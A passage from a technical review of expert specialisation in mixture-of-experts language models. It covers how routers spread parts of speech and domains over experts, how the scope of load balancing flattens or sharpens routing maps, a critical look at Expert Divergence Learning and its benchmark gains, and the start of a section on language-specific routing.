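The same ambiguity affects vocabulary specialisation. Expert 7 might receive 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" because the router responds to the word itself, or because the router sends that expert most of the text on religious pages. Checking which experts receive "the" on those pages would help to distinguish the two explanations. Muennighoff and colleagues compared the strength of vocabulary specialisation between domains, but that doesn't show whether the same token goes to different experts in different domains.

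For OpenMoE, the results for "ed" and "an" suggest that most of the contrast between domains would disappear under the control. OLMoE's arXiv expert is harder to explain by token identity. To receive nearly every arXiv token, it must receive "the", "of" and the commas there as well. If the router went by the token alone, the same expert would get those tokens on ordinary web pages too, which would put its C4 bar far above 12.5%. That doesn't fit with the more even spread of C4 text, so context probably plays a part, even in the first layer. (The router comes after that layer's attention, so some context is already available to it.)

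### December 2024: parts of speech

Jiang and colleagues based their remark about syntax on a few coloured samples. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) tested the idea on six models, using 5,000 English sentences with each word labelled as a noun, verb, punctuation and so on. For each part of speech in each layer, they found the k experts that handled it most and added up their share of its tokens, where k is the number of experts the router selects for each token. They then averaged the totals over layers and 13 parts of speech.

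They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the mix of parts of speech each expert received with the mix in the whole sample. Finally, they trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from the experts it passed through.

| Model | Experts selected | Share of the k busiest experts | Share under even use | Mean divergence | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
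| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.21 | .86 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.23 | .84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.60 | .89 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.60 | .80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.73 | .82 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.53 | .75 |

All six models concentrate each part of speech in some experts more than they would if they used every expert equally. The first measure somewhat overstates this, because an expert that handles a lot of English text of every kind raises the share for every part of speech. The divergence avoids this problem because it compares the mix of parts of speech within each expert, regardless of how much text the expert handles.

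Mixtral's specialisation by part of speech helps to explain its flat domain map. For a given part of speech, the two busiest experts receive half of the selections, twice what they would receive under an even split. Philosophy papers and biomedical abstracts probably contain similar proportions of nouns, verbs and punctuation, so experts that specialise by part of speech would receive similar amounts of both. Computer-generated maths exercises have different proportions, and they were the only subset that stood out.

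The study doesn't establish that routers respond to grammar, though. Always guessing a word's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, which is more accurate than predicting it from the routing path in any of the models. A router that chose experts purely by token, as Xue and colleagues propose, would therefore also look sensitive to parts of speech. Results for words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "run", would help distinguish the two explanations, but Antoine and colleagues don't report them separately.

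OLMoE has the largest gap between the first two percentages but the lowest prediction accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers encoded the paths as raw expert numbers. The numbering is arbitrary, so 64 numbers are harder for the network to learn from than 8.

### Why the two models differ

The most popular explanation is that Mixtral was upcycled from an ordinary model. In upcycling, developers copy a trained model's feed-forward network into every expert, add a new router and continue training. Chu, Ahn and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Mixture-of-Experts Specialization via Cluster-Aware Upcycling* (2026) that the experts therefore start out identical and the router random, which limits early specialisation. In February 2024, Xue and colleagues suggested that this was why Mixtral's experts didn't specialise in particular tokens as OpenMoE's did. Muennighoff and colleagues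 gave the same explanation for Mixtral's flat domain map that September.

Both teams relied on a December 2023 social media post in which Tianle Cai reported that Mixtral's weights were strongly correlated with those of Mistral 7B, Mistral AI's earlier model. This is good evidence that Mixtral was initialised from Mistral 7B, because two separately trained networks would normally arrange their internal units in unrelated orders. But the company does not confirm this in its main publications on the model. Its release announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), says the company trained "experts and routers simultaneously" on data from the open web, which is compatible with starting from Mistral 7B or from scratch. The January paper gives the two models the same architecture apart from the experts, but does not describe the initial weights. A user, DaehanKim, asked Mistral on the model's Hugging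 Face page, and the thread, *did Mixtral start from Mistral or from-scratch?*, contains Cai's post but no answer from the company.

Even if Mixtral was upcycled, that may not be why its map is flat. OpenMoE's developers trained it from scratch, and its domain map was also nearly flat. Muennighoff and colleagues list Qwen's mixture-of-experts models as upcycled, with random noise added to the copied weights, yet Qwen1.5-MoE had the highest mean divergence in the part-of-speech study.

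The number and size of the experts is another possible cause. Each Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens on average, so it has to handle many kinds of text, and its share of any domain's tokens can't exceed four times the chance level. OLMoE's limit is eight times. Mixtral also has only 28 possible pairs of experts per layer, while OLMoE has about 4.4 billion possible sets of eight. The part-of-speech results fit this explanation, since the two models that use a quarter of their experts for each token, Mixtral and DBRX, have by far the lowest divergences. DBRX has as many experts as Phi-3.5-MoE but selects twice as many for each token, and its divergence is about a third as large. But OpenMoE selects only 2 of its 32 experts and still had a flat domain map, so using a small fraction of the experts isn't sufficient for domain specialisation either.

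The training data could matter because load balancing limits how far a large domain can concentrate in a few experts. If a domain supplies half of the training tokens and the load is even, no expert can receive it at more than twice the chance level. Web pages made up 95% of OLMoE's data, so the router could send a small domain like arXiv almost anywhere without upsetting the balance. This might explain why code looked so even in OpenMoE, where it was half of the early training data, but not why books did, at 2% to 7%. The idea is hard to check for Mixtral. When the paper came out, Willison (2024) noted in *Mixtral of Experts* that the paper contained nothing about the training data. Still, philosophy papers were probably a small part of any training set, and their routing looked like that of everything else.

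Separating these causes would require pairs of models that differ in only one respect. Muennighoff and colleagues trained some such pairs, comparing an upcycled model with one trained from scratch, which caught up after about 500 billion tokens, and comparing layers of 8, 32 and 64 experts with the same total size. They reported these models' losses and benchmark scores, but not their routing maps.

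## How load balancing during training changes the map

The balancing rule may also cause a flat map, and researchers have trained models that differ in little except this rule. Load balancing spreads tokens evenly over the experts within a set of tokens that developers choose, called the balancing scope. The scope can be a single sequence (a few thousand tokens of training text), the few sequences on one device, or the whole batch used in one training step. A narrow scope can flatten the map even when the text has a domain structure that the router could use.

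### Balancing one sequence at a time

If the load has to be even within each training sequence, the router must spread the tokens of an all-legal sequence evenly over every expert. The same goes for a sequence of code or poetry, so training flattens every row of the heatmap. If the load only has to be even over a batch that contains all three, one expert can take most of the legal tokens while others take the code and the poetry.

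The invented layer with four experts shows the size of the effect. Suppose each sequence comes from one domain, and the router's average probabilities equal the fractions of tokens it sends to each expert (Pᵢ = fᵢ). For an English sequence, the balancing loss N · Σ fᵢPᵢ is then:

4 × (.60² + .25² + .05² + .10²) = 1.74

The Chinese and maths rows contain the same four numbers in a different order, so their loss is also 1.74. Over a batch with one sequence from each domain, the experts receive 25%, 25%, 23% and 27% of the tokens, and the loss is 1.002, close to the 1 that perfectly even use would give. A loss computed over the whole batch therefore barely changes this routing, while a loss computed on each sequence pushes every cell of the heatmap towards .25.

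Real routers don't have to satisfy Pᵢ = fᵢ, and when they don't, the loss can fall below 1 while the load is uneven. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give an example with two experts and six tokens. The first expert receives two tokens, for which the router gives it probability 1, and the second receives four, for which the router gives it probability .6. The second expert has twice the load, but the loss is only .93. In one of their training runs, the balancing loss also fell while the load became more uneven. A low balancing loss is therefore weak evidence of an even load, and counting the selections is a better check.

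Narrow scopes became common for practical reasons. Developers split each batch over many devices, and each device processes a micro-batch of a few sequences at a time. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most open-source training frameworks computed the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Developers also tend to fill a micro-batch with text from one domain.

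Speed is another reason to balance narrowly. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, separate two purposes of balancing that developers often treat as one. Preventing experts from going unused only requires that each expert gets enough tokens over the course of training. Keeping every device busy requires an even load in every micro-batch, so only this purpose calls for a narrow scope.

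Packing several documents into one sequence adds only a little variety. In Dolma 3, an open training corpus, documents average 1,650 tokens, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds about five of them. By contrast, a global batch in Falke and colleagues' larger experiments holds 2,240 sequences.

### Maps from 2024 and 2025

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, December 2024) maps expert load in two test models with 16 billion parameters each. DeepSeek trained one with a balancing loss on each sequence. The other had no balancing loss and used expert biases instead, which were adjusted after each step according to the load over the whole batch. DeepSeek ran both models on three domains from the Pile and plotted each expert's load relative to even use, so 1 is the chance level. The model without the loss showed stronger contrasts between domains, and this tended to hold in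 every layer.

Both models balanced the load during training, but with different methods and over different scopes. To separate the effects of method and scope, Liu and colleagues also trained small models with a balancing loss over the whole batch.

| Balancing rule | Validation loss, 1B model | Validation loss, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Loss on the whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
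| Biases, adjusted on the whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

Widening the scope of the loss gave the same improvement as replacing it with biases. This suggests that the wider scope also sharpened the maps, but none of the published maps show a model trained with a batch-wide loss. DeepSeek-V3 uses the biases together with a very weak loss on each sequence to guard against extreme imbalance.

A month later, Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, published maps of models trained with the same balancing loss applied over different scopes. The maps show how often each expert was selected for code, mathematics and English literature. With micro-batch balancing, literature tokens were spread almost evenly. A few experts stood out slightly for code and mathematics, but none exceeded 15%. With global-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 20% for mathematics, which is more than three times an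 even share (6.25% or less in these models). The micro-batch map is flatter, but its 15% ceiling is still more than twice an even share.

A wider scope also counts more tokens, which makes the estimate of each expert's load less noisy. To find out whether this explained the improvement, Qiu and colleagues trained a model whose balancing loss used a random sample of tokens from the global batch. The sample had as many tokens as a micro-batch but the variety of the whole batch. These are their results for a model with 3.4 billion parameters:

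| Balancing rule | Tokens counted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 sequences | 8.167 |
| Loss, half the weight | 4 sequences | 8.154 |
| Loss, one eighth of the weight | 4 sequences | 8.159 |
| Loss | random sample the size of 4 sequences | 8.041 |
| Loss | all 512 sequences | 8.038 |
| Biases | 4 sequences | 8.521 |
| Biases | all 512 sequences | 8.080 |

The random sample gave almost all of the improvement, so the variety of the text matters far more than the number of tokens. Weakening the micro-batch loss barely helped. The biases also did badly with a narrow scope, which fits with DeepSeek's results. But these figures measure how well the models predict text, and Qiu and colleagues don't report maps for the random sample. They also acknowledge that their evidence of specialisation is mainly selection frequencies.

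The scope used early in training has a lasting effect. In a longer run, a model balanced over 2 sequences throughout reached a perplexity of 7.383, and one balanced over 512 throughout reached 7.199. Switching from 2 to 512 after a tenth of the training gave 7.283, about half the improvement from using 512 throughout. This fits the finding that routing in OpenMoE and OLMoE settled early. The scope at the end of training may therefore not explain a finished model's map.

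Wider balancing slowed the training of Qiu and colleagues' largest model, with 43 billion parameters, by 5.8%, mostly because individual devices had uneven loads. Adding back a micro-batch loss at 1% of the global weight cut the slowdown to 2.6%, with little effect on perplexity.

Other developers have run into the same conflict. *EMO* (2026) describes a model trained to keep routing consistent within each document. Micro-batch balancing worked against this constraint and made training unstable, while global balancing allowed different documents to use different experts. The model in *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) also uses global-batch balancing, partly to encourage specialisation.

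### Amazon's testbed

In April 2026, Falke and colleagues at Amazon built an experiment that provides a correct answer to compare a model's map with, which researchers don't have for ordinary models. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They chose languages with different scripts so that even a single token would usually reveal its language. The standard model has one mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts and top-4 routing, which is enough for each of the eight languages to have four experts of its own.

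The correct answer comes from a reference router, which reserves four experts for each language. A token specific to Thai can go only to the four Thai experts, and since the router sends each token to four experts, it goes to all of them. Tokens that aren't specific to a language can go to any expert.

To decide which tokens were language-specific, the team trained a classifier to predict the language from a single token. It was right 79% of the time. Digits, punctuation and names appear in many languages, so the classifier often mislabelled them or had low confidence in its predictions. The team gave it no context because an earlier version with attention could label even a comma correctly from the surrounding words.

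Falke and colleagues then varied the fraction of tokens that had to use the reserved experts. Validation loss was lowest when this fraction was about half, and that version beat every learned router they tested. Reserving experts for all tokens gave the worst result, even though the data had been chosen to separate cleanly. In that case, the layer amounts to eight separate networks, each of which has to learn digits and punctuation from one language's text alone.

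### Purity and utilisation

Falke and colleagues score a learned router on two measures. Routing purity is the average, over experts, of each expert's largest domain share:

purity = (1/N) · Σ max P(domain | expert i), summed over all N experts

In the four-expert example with equal samples, the largest shares are .80 for A, .33 for B, .86 for C and .75 for D, so purity, their average, is .69. Purity would be 1 if every expert received only one domain. If all the rows of the heatmap were identical, it would be .33 with three equal domains and .125 with the testbed's eight. The team calculates purity only on the language-specific tokens, so a shared expert for commas doesn't lower the score.

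Expert utilisation measures how evenly the experts share the load:

utilisation = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/N), summed over all N experts

Here fᵢ is expert i's load, the fraction of all selections that go to it. Utilisation is the sum of these loads, with each capped at an even share. In the example, the loads of .25, .25, .23 and .27 give a utilisation of .98. If expert A received every selection, utilisation would be .25.

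Purity weights every expert equally, so nearly idle experts that look like specialists by chance can raise it even if the busy experts are generalists. High purity is therefore more informative when utilisation is also high.

### The 98 configurations

Falke and colleagues trained 98 versions of the small model, each on about 10.5 billion tokens. They varied the scope of the balancing (1, 2, 8, 16 or all 64 sequences in the batch), its strength and the method. The methods included the balancing loss, expert biases, balanced assignment and Sinkhorn routing. Balanced assignment gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens, while Sinkhorn routing repeatedly rescales the router's scores until the load is approximately even.

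With a scope of one sequence, weakening the balancing loss raised purity but lowered utilisation, in an almost linear trade-off. With wider scopes, models could score well on both. The choice of method mattered much less than the scope, and all four methods worked well when the scope was wide enough. The same pattern appeared with seven languages instead of eight, or 40 experts instead of 32.

A cap on the number of tokens an expert can take from a micro-batch, similar to the one in Switch Transformers, can cancel this benefit. When Falke and colleagues added such a cap, purity fell. Under strict caps, strong balancing over a narrow scope gave the lowest validation loss. A model trained with a wide scope can therefore still have a flat map if the cap was strict.

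On the testbed data, models with a higher combined score for purity and utilisation tended to have lower validation loss, with a rank correlation of −.80. Falke and colleagues then trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma 3, and the correlation between those losses and the testbed scores was only −.28. They conclude that validation loss on ordinary text is too noisy to compare routers at this size. The weak correlation could also mean that a configuration's ability to separate eight scripts is a poor predictor of its performance on ordinary text.

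They also tested scope on models 35 times larger, with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma 3. Utilisation was about .96 at scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences, but validation loss improved as the scope widened. The largest gains were on specialised text such as arXiv papers and mathematics. This is good evidence that a wider scope helps larger models, but the evidence that it helps through specialisation is indirect, because the team didn't report purity for these models.

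High purity on the testbed may not carry over to subjects such as law and medicine, because scripts are unusually easy to separate. The classifier usually identified the language from one token, and the team measured purity on the tokens that were easiest to classify. A router that used only the token, without its context, could therefore score very well. Legal and medical texts in English share most of their common words, so the same router would separate them far less. The testbed shows that a wide scope lets experts divide easily separated text, but not how far they would divide harder text.

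### Two explanations for a flat map

A model's map may be flat because domain structure didn't help it predict text, or because the balancing rule kept the router from using that structure, and the map looks the same either way. Qiu and colleagues think micro-batch balancing partly explains why the developers of Mixtral and OpenMoE found so little specialisation by domain. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that OpenMoE used micro-batch balancing, while Qwen3 balances over the global batch. But nobody has retrained Mixtral or OpenMoE with balancing over a wider scope to see whether their maps would change.

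Narrow balancing scopes are still in use. In October 2026, Tao and colleagues wrote that the Allen Institute for AI's training code offered a balancing loss over one sequence or one device's micro-batch, but not over the global batch. Anyone publishing a map should therefore state the scope of the balancing loss and any cap on the experts' load.

Global-batch balancing makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an even load still limits how much a dominant domain can concentrate in a few experts. Falke and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every language the same amount of text.

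In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) tested the effect of a single dominant domain. They continued training the released OLMoE model with expert biases, either on a mix of six domains or on code alone. Using equal samples from seven domains, they measured the mutual information between a token's domain and the experts it selects. Mutual information is zero if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions, and 1.95 if each expert serves only one domain. The original OLMoE scored .141, about 7% of the maximum, even though its map looks uneven.

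After training on the mix, the score was almost the same with the biases (.145) as without any balancing (.146). After training on code alone, it was lower with the biases (.074) than without balancing (.137). To even out the load, the biases had to spread the code over all the experts, and they also made the other domains' routing more alike.

Hou and Yurtsever then set the biases to zero in the model trained on code, without training it further. The score rose from .074 to .111, and the model predicted both code and the other domains slightly better. More than half of the lost contrast had come from applying the biases when selecting experts, while the router's own scores still distinguished the domains. If a model uses biases, a researcher can therefore draw its map with and without them to see how much they flatten it.

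## Training experts to separate by domain: Expert Divergence Learning

A wide balancing scope lets a router separate domains but doesn't encourage it to. Li and colleagues at Alibaba designed Expert Divergence Learning to encourage this separation. The method labels every piece of training text with a domain, such as English or maths, and penalises the router for routing differently labelled texts similarly. Li and colleagues drew heatmaps and triangle plots of models trained with and without the penalty, so the two kinds of picture can be compared on the same models.

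### The divergence loss

At every mixture-of-experts layer, each training step adds four calculations:

1. Average the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a sequence.
2. Average the results over all the sequences in the batch that have the same label. This gives one distribution over the experts for each domain.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between every pair of domains.
4. Take the negative logarithm of each divergence and average over the pairs.

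For two domains with distributions p and q, the divergence is:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the entropy, here with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). The divergence reaches its maximum, log 2 or .69, when the two domains have no expert in common. The new loss is:

L_ED = average over pairs of −log(JS + ε)

The constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Li and colleagues add L_ED to the language-modelling loss with a weight of 0.0005, along with an ordinary balancing loss with a weight of 0.001.

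If the router's average probabilities in the four-expert example equal the routing shares, the divergence is .27 between English and Chinese, .24 between Chinese and maths, and .20 between English and maths. The negative logarithms of these values are 1.29, 1.43 and 1.62, which average to an L_ED of 1.45. L_ED would fall to .37 if no two domains shared an expert.

The logarithm makes the push strongest for the domains that are most alike, because raising a divergence from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the loss by as much as raising one from 0.2 to 0.4.

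L_ED is lowest when every expert serves a single domain, but this arrangement gave the worst validation loss in Amazon's testbed. If L_ED has a small weight, the language-modelling loss can still keep some experts shared across domains.

The average in step 1 covers all experts, including those a token doesn't select. A router could therefore lower the loss somewhat by moving probability among unselected experts, without changing the text any expert receives.

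Li and colleagues define both extra losses over a "batch", without saying whether this means the global batch or the sequences on one device. Their global batch of a million tokens holds about 120 full-length sequences, so each of their 64 GPUs would process about two. If the losses are computed on each device separately, L_ED can compare at most a few domains, and balancing the load over two sequences would work against the separation that L_ED encourages.

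### Two kinds of routing diversity

Li and colleagues justify the method by splitting the diversity of a layer's routing into two parts. Let pₜ be the router's distribution for token t, q_d the average distribution for domain d, and q the average over all T tokens. Total diversity is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tokens' distributions from q:

total = (1/T) Σ KL(pₜ ‖ q), summed over all tokens

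Each divergence equals −H(pₜ) − Σ pₜ(i) log q(i), summed over the experts i. Averaging over the tokens turns pₜ(i) into q(i), so the second term becomes the entropy of q:

total = H(q) − average of H(pₜ)

The next step is to subtract and add back the average entropy of the domains' distributions, weighting each domain by its number of tokens:

between domains = H(q) − average of H(q_d)

within domains = average of H(q_d) − average of H(pₜ)

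The total is the sum of a between-domain part, which measures how far the domains' average routing is from the overall average, and a within-domain part, which measures how much routing varies among tokens of the same domain.

The four-expert example uses hard routing. The router assigns all of each token's probability to one expert, so H(pₜ) is zero. With equal samples, the overall load is nearly even, and H(q) is 1.39 nats. Each domain's row has an entropy of 1.03, so the within-domain part is 1.03 and the between-domain part is 0.35. Domain therefore accounts for a quarter of the routing diversity, even though the heatmap looks strongly divided.

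The contrast between a heatmap's rows reflects only that quarter. The rest comes from differences among tokens of the same domain, such as commas going to one expert and nouns to another. Under hard routing, one can calculate the size of this within-domain part from the rows, but the rows don't show which tokens go to which expert.

With hard routing, the between-domain part equals the mutual information between domain and expert, which Hou and Yurtsever measured in OLMoE. In *Mod-Squad*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) had already trained image models to maximise the same quantity, using tasks such as depth estimation and edge detection instead of domains. Their model has a separate router for each task, whereas a language model's router has to infer the domain from the hidden state.

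Li and colleagues found that using the between-domain part directly as the loss worked less well than comparing pairs of domains. They prove that when M domains have equal weight and their distributions are close together, the pairwise divergences add up to about M²/4 times the between-domain part. In the example, this formula gives 0.79, while the true sum is 0.71.

Expert Divergence Learning argues that the balancing loss raises total diversity and that L_ED makes more of this diversity fall between domains rather than within them. But the between-domain part could also grow without the within-domain part shrinking, for instance if the router became more confident about each token. The paper doesn't report either part for its trained models, so it isn't clear which happened.

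### Models and labels

Li and colleagues trained models based on the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 3, 8 and 15 billion parameters. Each model has 16 layers and was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 40% were English web text, 40% Chinese web text and 20% mathematics. At each size, they trained a baseline without L_ED, a model with 3 labels and one with 49.

The 3 labels are the data sources. To create the 49 labels, the team used classifiers to sort the English and the Chinese text into 24 topics each, such as health, law or sport, and kept mathematics as a single label. The labels are needed only during training. The extra calculations slowed training of the 15B model by about 1% with 3 labels and 2% with 49.

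The two schemes train the router to make rather different distinctions. Three labels form three pairs, two of which include maths. Forty-nine labels form 1,176 pairs, of which 552 compare two topics in the same language and only 48 include maths. The 49-label loss also separates the same topic in different languages, so it pushes English and Chinese cooking pages towards different experts.

### The heatmaps and triangle plots

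The main heatmaps show layers 0, 4 and 14 of the 15B models, with a row each for English, Chinese and maths and a column for each of the 96 experts. The preferred experts for the three domains overlap a good deal in the baseline and are more distinct in the 49-label model. The contrast is especially clear in layer 4. Li and colleagues report the same tendency across all 16 layers.

The triangle plots for these three layers show the change for individual experts. The baseline's dots cluster near the centre. In the models trained with L_ED, many dots lie closer to the corners, and the effect is again stronger in the 49-label model.

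In a fully separated layer, every dot would be in a corner. If each expert also handled an equal share of the training tokens, about 38 of the 96 experts would be in the English corner, 38 in the Chinese corner and 19 in the maths corner.

The positions of the baseline's dots show what ordinary training produced. The other models were trained to lower L_ED, which falls as the domain distributions in step 2 move apart. Those distributions are the rows of a heatmap of averaged probabilities, so a divided map for these models mainly confirms that the training worked. Li and colleagues drew the map from held-out texts, so it also shows that the separation carries over to new texts.

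The corners are therefore not independent evidence of expertise. A router could lower L_ED considerably by sending Chinese characters to some experts and digits and mathematical symbols to others, without distinguishing subjects. Comparing how the same tokens are routed in different domains would help rule this out, but the team didn't publish such a comparison.

The pictures also show little about the 49 topics, because all the topics in one language share a corner. The published heatmaps have three rows, but checking whether the router learned to separate health from law would take 49, one per topic.

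### Shuffling the router

Experts can be near-copies of each other even when the map is divided. English could go to one expert and Chinese to another with almost the same weights. Li and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the rows of the router matrix W, one layer at a time, while leaving the experts in place. After the shuffle, tokens that shared an expert still share one, but it is usually the wrong one. For example, all the tokens meant for expert A might go to C, and those meant for C to D.

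They then measured how much perplexity rose on the held-out texts. It rose for every layer of every model, with peaks at layers 0, 4 and 14, whereas shuffling identical experts would have made no difference. The rise was mostly larger in the models trained with L_ED than in the baseline, and by far the largest was at layer 4 of the 49-label model.

The shuffle test is better evidence than the maps, because L_ED has no term for the damage a shuffle does. The experts in the trained models are harder to swap, so they must have learned different things. The test doesn't identify what they learned, though, because an expert that only processes digits would be just as hard to replace as one that stores facts about Chinese history.

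The baseline's experts sit near the centre of the triangle in layers 0, 4 and 14, yet shuffling does the most damage in those layers. Experts can evidently have distinct functions without specialising in a domain.

The larger rise in the trained models may also partly reflect the domain separation already visible in the map. An expert that has received almost no English during training will probably handle English badly, whatever it has learned about Chinese. The more completely the router separates the domains, the less the shuffled tokens resemble those each expert was trained on. Shuffling only among experts that favour the same domain could test this. If perplexity rose almost as much, most of the damage would be unrelated to domains.

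The size of the rise in perplexity also depends on the rest of the layer. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a similar test on small models, which replaced the learned router with uniform routing in one layer at a time. In early and middle layers, perplexity rose much less in a model with a shared expert than in models without one. A small rise can therefore occur because another component does much of the layer's processing, rather than because the routed experts are alike.

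Even a measurable rise may have little effect on a model's answers. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the router with uniform random selection in one layer at a time, across the deeper half of three released models. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. The smallest drop was in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Li and colleagues scaled down for their experiments. Huang and colleagues did not test layers 0 and 4, where two of Li and colleagues' three peaks occur.

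### Benchmark scores

If separation produces better experts, the models should perform better. Li and colleagues report average scores on seven multiple-choice tests, two in Chinese (C-Eval and CMMLU) and five in English (MMLU, two versions of ARC and two of RACE).

| Model | Experts selected | Baseline | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 4 of 64 | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8B | 4 of 60 | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
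| 15B | 8 of 96 | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The 49-label models have the highest average at every size, but the gains are small, and guessing would score about 25 on most of these tests. With 3 labels, the 3B model did slightly worse than its baseline. Li and colleagues say that the benefit grows with model size, which is true with 3 labels (differences of −.15, +.44 and +.75) but not clearly so with 49 (+.78, +.67 and +1.06).

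Much of the improvement comes from the two ARC tests, which consist of school science questions. In the 15B model with 49 labels, the harder test, ARC-Challenge, accounts for half of the average gain. With 3 labels, the two ARC tests account for all of the gain, and the average score on the other five tests falls by about 0.2 points.

The ARC-Challenge result is based on very few questions. All nine scores in the main results are whole multiples of 1/295. AI2 (2018), which created the benchmark, divided it into a training set, a development set of 299 questions and a test set of 1,172, so the team probably used the development set and left out a few questions. The 15B model's score rose from 88 correct answers (29.83%) to 99 (33.56%), and each of these scores has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

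To check that the gains weren't noise, Li and colleagues also tested the 15B models after 94, 96 and 98 billion tokens. Across these three checkpoints and the final one, the baseline averaged 35.59, the 3-label model 36.36 and the 49-label model 36.69, with standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.21. They call the 1.10-point gap between the baseline and the 49-label model statistically significant because it is more than three standard deviations.

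But the four checkpoints come from a single run of each model, so they share their initial weights and nearly all of their training. The spread among them therefore doesn't directly measure how much a second run would differ. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random initial weights. The models' final ARC-Challenge scores had a standard deviation of 0.87 points, on about four times as many questions.

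Noise between checkpoints is still a good guide to which benchmarks are unreliable, though it needn't be the same size as the noise between runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that benchmarks whose scores vary more between checkpoints at the end of a run also vary more between runs with different initial weights (R² = .82) or a different data order (R² = .86).

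The checkpoint scores don't all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. For example, the baseline's ARC-Challenge score after 96 billion tokens is 30.05%, which would be 88.6 correct answers out of 295. The team may have averaged several evaluations of the earlier checkpoints, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The results of longer training are more reassuring. After 150 billion tokens, the average scores were 37.08 for the baseline, 37.86 with 3 labels and 38.12 with 49. Both labelled models beat the baseline on all seven tests, and ARC-Challenge accounted for only about an eighth of the 49-label model's gain. A few lucky answers on ARC-Challenge are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although each model was again trained only once.

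The language-modelling loss was also lower with L_ED at all three sizes, including in the 3B model with 3 labels, whose benchmark average fell. Li and colleagues also added L_ED to an 8B model that already used a different specialisation loss, taken from Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. Validation loss fell from 2.797 to 2.779 on Chinese and from 1.756 to 1.753 on maths, but stayed at 3.191 on English. If better specialists caused these improvements, the English experts in this model apparently did not benefit.

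### Separation with other labels

Li and colleagues also trained an 8B model with a separate label for every document, so L_ED pushed all documents apart, even those on the same subject. The model averaged 34.88 over three late checkpoints, compared with 35.12 for the baseline. They conclude that separation helps only when the labels group similar texts together.

The comparison fits that explanation, but it changes both the number of labels and their meaning. A control with 49 randomly assigned labels would have kept the number the same. The 0.24-point gap is also small enough that a second run might reverse it.

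Training can use document boundaries to produce domain structure without domain labels. In *EMO*, the router selects a pool of experts for each document and sends all the document's tokens to experts in that pool. Documents on the same subject can share a pool, whereas the version of L_ED that gives each document its own label pushes their routing apart. The EMO model routed 24 web topics much more distinctly than a standard model with the same architecture and training data.

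EMO's developers also tested whether the experts used most for a domain can handle it without the rest. They ranked the experts by routing probability on a few examples and removed the lower-ranked ones. With a quarter of the experts left, the EMO model lost about 1 percentage point on subject exams, while the standard model lost about 10. Li and colleagues didn't run such a test, so we don't know whether the experts in their maths corner could do mathematics without the others.

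The EMO model's more distinct routing made its experts easier to use separately, but with all its experts available, the model scored slightly below the standard model on four of five groups of benchmarks.

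## Experts that specialise in languages

Routers also send different languages to different experts, even though no loss term rewards this, and they usually separate languages more clearly than subjects. In OpenMoE, routing was nearly uniform across subjects, but translations of the same talk tended to go to different experts. In Amazon's testbed, routers with a wide balancing scope clearly separated eight languages. Two later studies mapped how large released models route languages at each layer, then changed the routing during inference to see how the answers changed.

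### The same sentences in 13 languages

English and Chinese web pages differ in subject as well as language, so a heatmap comparing them mixes the two differences. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in subject by using parallel text from FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. They compared English with 12 other languages, from French and Chinese to Odia and Bambara, in OLMoE, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

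Translations don't match word for word, so the team couldn't compare routing token by token. Instead, they did the following for each layer:

1. Average the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a sentence, which gives one distribution over the experts.
2. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each translation and the English version.
3. Divide it by an estimate of the largest divergence possible.
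4. Average over all the sentences.

Step 3 is there because routers become more confident in deeper layers, and concentrated distributions have more room to differ than even ones. For two distributions p and q over E experts, the result is:

normalised divergence = JS(p, q) / (log E − ½H(p) − ½H(q))

The divisor is the same as the divergence, except that log E, the highest possible entropy, replaces the first term, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. For the English and Chinese rows of the four-expert example, the ratio is .27/.35, or .78.

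### High at both ends, low in the middle

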